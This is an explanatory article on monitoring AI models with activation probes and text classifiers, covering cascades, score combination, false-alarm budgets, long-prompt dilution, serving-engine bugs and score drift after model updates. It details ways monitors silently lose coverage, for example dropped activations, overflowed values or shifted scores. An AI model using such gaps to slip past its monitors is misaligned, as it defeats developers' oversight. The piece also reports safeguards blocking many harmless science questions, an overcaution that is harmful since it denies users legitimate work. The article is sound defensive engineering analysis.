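Suppose the threshold is 2 for either detector and for their weighted average. If the probe scores an exchange at 5 and the classifier scores it at −3, an OR rule raises an alarm. Averaging doesn't, because the classifier's low score, which indicates a harmless exchange, pulls the average down to 1.4. An AND rule is stricter than averaging, since a score below 2 from either detector prevents an alarm. A probe score of 5 and a classifier score of 0 would fail the AND rule, but their average of 2.75 is enough to raise an alarm.

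At equal thresholds, averaging never flags an exchange that an OR rule would let through. But harmless text seldom gets a high score from both detectors, so the developer can lower the threshold for the average without adding false alarms. The following figures assume the same normally distributed scores as before, with harmful exchanges averaging 3 standard deviations above harmless ones, and a combined false-positive rate of 0.05%. One detector alone catches 39% of harmful exchanges. If the two detectors' errors are independent, an OR rule catches 53% and the weighted average catches 82%. With a correlation of 0.5 between the scores, the average catches 57%.

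Averaging the two detectors' scores works because both detectors look for the same harm. A developer with many domains could therefore average the scores within each domain and apply an OR rule across domains.

The cascade also limits how much averaging can help. If a harmful exchange scores below the probe's escalation threshold, the classifier never receives it, so it can't correct the mistake.

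To find out why the combination worked, Cunningham and colleagues used Spearman correlation to measure how similarly the detectors ranked the same exchanges. They compared a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 and two text classifiers, one about a third the size of the other. The two classifiers' scores correlated more with each other than the probe's scores did with the larger classifier's. Averaging the probe with the larger classifier also worked better than averaging the two classifiers. The team trained all three on data from the same source, so the difference probably comes from what the detectors read and how they are built.

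The roughly 7,000 exchanges in this comparison all came from testers who were trying to get weapons information, so the result is better evidence about shared misses than about shared false alarms on ordinary traffic. The comparison was also between a probe and a text classifier, and two probes that read the same activations may share more errors.

### Ten such probes for ten domains

If a developer built ten probes like this one, for ten domains, and each escalated 5.5% of traffic independently of the others, the share that at least one probe escalated would be

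1 − (1 − 0.055)¹⁰ ≈ 43%

This is a calculation, because Cunningham and colleagues observed only one probe and nobody has reported running such a system. The true share could be anywhere from 5.5% to 55%, depending on how much the probes' alarms overlap. It would be about 33% if the alarms of any two probes had a correlation of 0.09, the value used earlier for Chang and colleagues' model of partly overlapping detectors.

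The effect on compute depends on the second stage. If one classifier covers all ten domains and reads each escalated exchange once, it accounts for almost all of the cascade's compute, so escalating 43% of traffic instead of 5.5% would multiply the total by about eight. The cascade would then use about 27% as much compute as the oldest system, up from 3.5%, which is roughly what Anthropic's cascade without a probe used. The probes would still use almost no compute, but most of the savings they made possible would be lost.

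If each domain has its own second classifier, an exchange that three probes escalate needs three readings. The developer therefore pays for 55 readings per 100 exchanges, however much the escalations overlap.

Final refusals also add up. Classifiers for ten domains that each refuse 0.05% of traffic would together refuse up to 0.5%, more than the 0.38% that Cunningham and colleagues say made the first classifiers hard to deploy. To keep total escalations at 5.5%, the developer would have to limit each probe to escalating about 0.55% of traffic. The probes would then miss some harmful exchanges that they escalate at the current threshold.

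### Gemini's probes and long inputs

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. False alarms are hard to avoid because such requests resemble legitimate security work and, to a lesser extent, ordinary programming. The team trained the probes on short prompts and some multi-turn conversations, then tested them on different kinds of material, including long documents and random long traffic.

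Long prompts caused particular trouble. An attention probe takes a weighted average over tokens, with weights that add up to one. If the token that reveals an attack gets 100 times the raw weight of an ordinary token, it contributes half of the average in a prompt of 100 tokens but only 0.1% in a prompt of 100,000. The team's MultiMax design avoids this dilution by computing several scores for each token, taking the highest value of each score across the prompt and adding these maxima.

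Training on long prompts would also have helped, but it required more than ten times the resources for similar results. Kramár and colleagues found that good performance on unfamiliar data required varied training examples as well as the design change, and that conversations with several turns and disguised requests remained difficult.

Probes trained on the same short texts would all have this problem at once when users start pasting in whole reports or code repositories, even if the probes detect unrelated traits.

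Kramár and colleagues also combined the probe in a cascade with a general-purpose language model prompted to judge whether a request is harmful. The cascade clears requests that the probe scores below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper one, and sends the rest to the language model. They measured error as a weighted mix of misses and false alarms, with the most weight on false alarms. When about 8% of cases went to the language model, the cascade had a lower error than either detector alone. A cascade that cost about a fiftieth as much as sending everything to the language model still had a lower error than that model alone. The error bars are wide.

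In Anthropic's Claude system, a second classifier contributes to the score of every exchange that the probe escalates, whereas in the Gemini cascade, a probe score above the upper threshold is final. If a developer ran ten probes as in the Gemini cascade and combined them with an OR rule, their most confident false alarms would add up, with no second detector to remove them.

The findings informed Google's deployment of probes against cyberattack misuse in public versions of Gemini. The published error rates come from test datasets, so they don't measure how often the deployed probes interrupt ordinary users.

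### Monitoring a cyberattack as it unfolds

An AI agent may work for hours on a task that turns harmful only halfway through. To catch this, Alfano and colleagues at Reflection AI built the Iris Cyber Probe, which runs on the company's own model, Beam, and updates its score at every token. The probe is a small recurrent network with about 350,000 parameters. Its recurrence makes the score depend on earlier activations as well as the current one.

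The team split each training conversation into chunks, such as one request or one action, and labelled each chunk separately. Labelling whole conversations would have trained the probe to score a refusal as harmful whenever it followed a harmful request. With chunk labels, the probe's score can fall if the model refuses and rise again if it later starts to help.

At thresholds meant to flag 5% of harmless sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks in the test set. Kimi K3, given the text and a written policy, caught 72.7%. The true gap may be smaller, because a language model labelled the probe's training data and the test left out chunks on which that model's answers conflicted. Those chunks are probably among the hardest to classify.

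With thresholds fixed, the false-positive rate depended heavily on the traffic.

| Harmless traffic | Flagged by the probe | Flagged by Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| 3,217 coding sessions | 0.56% | 0.03% |
| 750 requests about cybersecurity | 5.73% | 2.93% |

The probe had a large lead over Kimi K3 on long agent sessions but only a small one on isolated requests. Of 1,000 harmful cybersecurity requests, the probe caught 78.7% and Kimi K3 caught 75.5%. The probe's two false-positive rates differed tenfold, so a rate from a service used mainly by programmers would be a poor guide to the rate on one used mainly by security analysts.

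Alfano and colleagues also measured the delay the probe adds when it runs inside SGLang, a program that serves a model to many users at once. The system held back each token until its score arrived. With 64 simultaneous users and the probe sharing the model's four graphics processors, output fell by 4.8%, and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe its own fifth processor reduced the loss of output to 0.6%. The probe needs little arithmetic, so most of this delay probably comes from scheduling and waiting. They measured only one probe. Several probes might add much less delay if they shared one scoring step than if each made the model wait.

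### Several probes in one serving engine

The *Undercurrent* software runs each probe either inline or asynchronously. The model pauses while an inline probe runs, and the probe can stop the reply before the next token. An asynchronous probe receives copies of the activations through a queue and scores them in the background, so it doesn't delay the model, but its result may arrive late.

In the GPT-2 timing tests, Khatri also ran eight asynchronous probes, and a mixed set of four asynchronous and four inline probes. The inline probes in the mixed set took 0.39 milliseconds per token, and the model's speed stayed within 7% of its speed without probes. GPT-2 handled one request at a time, so the tests don't show how eight probes would behave on a busy server.

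A slow probe can miss tokens without giving any wrong score. Khatri tested an asynchronous probe that took 100 milliseconds per activation, about twice as long as GPT-2 needed for a token. The probe scored only 479 to 503 of 1,008 activations when the queue could discard some, and all of them when it couldn't, but then output speed fell by 53%. For a set of probes, discarded activations create a coverage gap that won't appear in the table of harms and probes if the developer measured coverage offline, where every probe had time to finish.

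Inline probes can have a time limit, and the developer chooses what happens when a probe exceeds it. If the software lets the reply continue, that probe provides no protection. If the software stops the reply, a timeout on a harmless request has the same effect as a false alarm. Suppose the software stops the reply and each of ten probes times out on 0.1% of harmless requests. If the timeouts were independent, they would stop about 1% of those requests, enough to reach a 1% limit on false alarms even if no probe misjudged a text. Timeouts are unlikely to be independent, however, because a busy processor slows all the probes at once.

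Mistakes in collecting activations can also affect every probe at once. A serving engine such as vLLM packs tokens from many users into one table of numbers and rearranges it at every step, so the monitoring software has to work out each time which row belongs to which user. If it got this wrong, every probe could score one user's text and stop another user's reply.

For Llama-type models, vLLM's layers return two sets of values, and the residual stream is their sum. Software that reads only the first set gives every residual-stream probe the wrong input. This mistake may not cause a crash, because both sets have the same size. Khatri guards against it by generating text from the same prompt in two engines and checking that their activations differ by no more than a thousandth, whereas reading only the first set would produce an error of around 100%.

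### Changes that move every probe

Even when the software collects the correct activations, their values depend on how the engine computes them, because computers store numbers with limited precision and the order of additions affects the rounding. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured the effect on 768 sentiment and spam probes in three language models. Khatri varied the numerical format and the batch size (the number of texts the model processes together) and compared each probe's classifications of the same texts.

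Only 0.076% of verdicts changed when the probes read the last token of the prompt, but 2.8% changed by the twentieth token of the reply. Most of the extra changes came from differences in the text. With bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, changing the batch size led the model to a different token in 25% of cases by that point, because rounding had changed its choice between two almost equally likely words. Only 0.12% to 0.15% of verdicts changed where the tokens matched at every recorded position, compared with 12.9% by the twentieth token where they didn't.

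These changes mostly cancelled out. At the twentieth token, 6,671 verdicts changed from negative to positive and 6,813 changed the other way, and AUC changed by no more than 0.05 percentage points. Ordinary rounding should therefore have little effect on a set's combined false-positive rate. It can still change several probes' verdicts on a particular exchange, because they all read the same altered reply. Safety probes in real systems may be more sensitive than these, since they run at stricter thresholds on harder cases. Khatri also didn't test quantised weights, where the model itself is stored at lower precision.

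Gemma-3-4B failed completely in the format float16, which can't represent numbers above 65,504, because its activations overflowed. In three of the four layers that Khatri recorded, every value became "not a number", the code that computers use for an undefined result. Under the usual rules of computer arithmetic, such a value never counts as greater than a threshold, so probes that read those layers and use a simple comparison would raise no false alarms and catch no harm. A developer would probably notice this quickly, because the model's own outputs were undefined too.

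A new model version is more likely to cause a lasting shift, because it changes the activations while the probes still use the directions learned from the old version. If the update moves the activations in a consistent way, the scores of probes with similar weight vectors all shift in the same direction on every text.

Ten independent probes, each with a false-positive rate of 0.1% and the normally distributed scores used above, have a combined false-positive rate of about 1%. The table shows the effect of an update that moves the scores by half a standard deviation.

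| Effect of the update | Combined false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| All ten scores rise | 4.7% |
| Five rise and five fall | 2.5% |
| All ten scores fall | 0.2% |

If all the scores fall, each probe catches 28% of the harm it is meant to detect, down from 46%. False alarms also fall, so a developer who tracked only those would think the probes had improved. The developer could detect the loss by running a small set of known harmful exchanges through the probes after every update.

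A cascade gives only partial protection. Its second classifier reads text, so it doesn't depend on the updated model's activations, but it checks only the exchanges that the probes escalate. If scores rose by the same half a standard deviation, a probe that escalates 5.5% of harmless traffic would escalate about 13.6%. If scores fell, some harmful exchanges that used to reach the classifier would no longer reach it.

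Gao treats monitors going stale after model updates as a separate problem from calibration, and more data from the old model can't solve it. Cunningham and colleagues tested their design on Claude Sonnet 4, and for the production system they used a probe that reads Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations.

### What developers disclose

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) described two products built on the same model. Fable is open to everyone and has safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations with legitimate work in these fields can apply to use Mythos instead. Separate access may reduce false alarms without changing the detectors, because the people most likely to ask harmless questions about dangerous subjects can move to Mythos.

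The newsletter article *Behold Mythos!* lists five restricted subjects for the earlier Fable 5: security, biology, chemistry, building advanced AI, and distillation, which means training another model on Fable's answers. The number of detectors may be different, because one classifier may cover several subjects and one subject may have a cascade of several detectors.

According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry together switched users to a less capable model in under 5% of sessions. This figure includes sessions in which the safeguards were right to act, so it is not a false-positive rate. It is also not comparable with the 0.05% of exchanges in the Claude Sonnet 4.5 test, because it counts sessions. If each session had 20 exchanges, each with the same independent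 chance of triggering the safeguards, a session rate of 5% would correspond to about 0.26% of exchanges.

Two months after launch, Anthropic reported in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that an update had cut biology-related switches by about 85% in its testing. The effect on the total depends on what share of the original switches concerned biology. If the total was 5% of sessions, it would fall to about 2.9% with half of the switches for biology alone, but only to about 4.6% with a tenth.

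In its system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic compares false alarms qualitatively. The new cybersecurity classifiers block fewer harmless uses than Fable 5's did at launch, but they are more likely to act than those on Opus 5, another Anthropic model. Because Fable 5.1 is better at hacking, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin and accepted that the classifiers would block some harmless requests.

Safeguards that act in few sessions overall can still affect some users often. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports independent tests of Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. With the safeguards in place, the model's accuracy fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, so they prevented a correct answer on at least 37.6% of the questions. Across all sessions, the safeguards acted in fewer than 5%.

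OpenAI's statements about GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, concern a different kind of risk. OpenAI monitors all of the model's tool use in its public products for misaligned behaviour, meaning actions that go against what its developers or users intend, and says this takes significant computing resources. Before the launch, OpenAI also described protections against misuse and monitoring that can stop potentially unauthorised activity. OpenAI doesn't specify in either statement whether the monitors read activations or text. Kramár and colleagues' results at Google are for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a probe's error rates on that model can't be assumed to apply to Gemini 4.

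None of these statements gives the number of detectors on a model, the false-positive rate of each on ordinary traffic, or how often two of them flag the same harmless exchange. Without those figures, an outsider can't tell how close a system is to its limit. A rate just under 5% of sessions could come from five detectors that each act in about 1% of sessions and never overlap, or from five that nearly always act together. A sixth detector of the same kind would bring the total to almost 6% in the first case and add almost nothing in the second.
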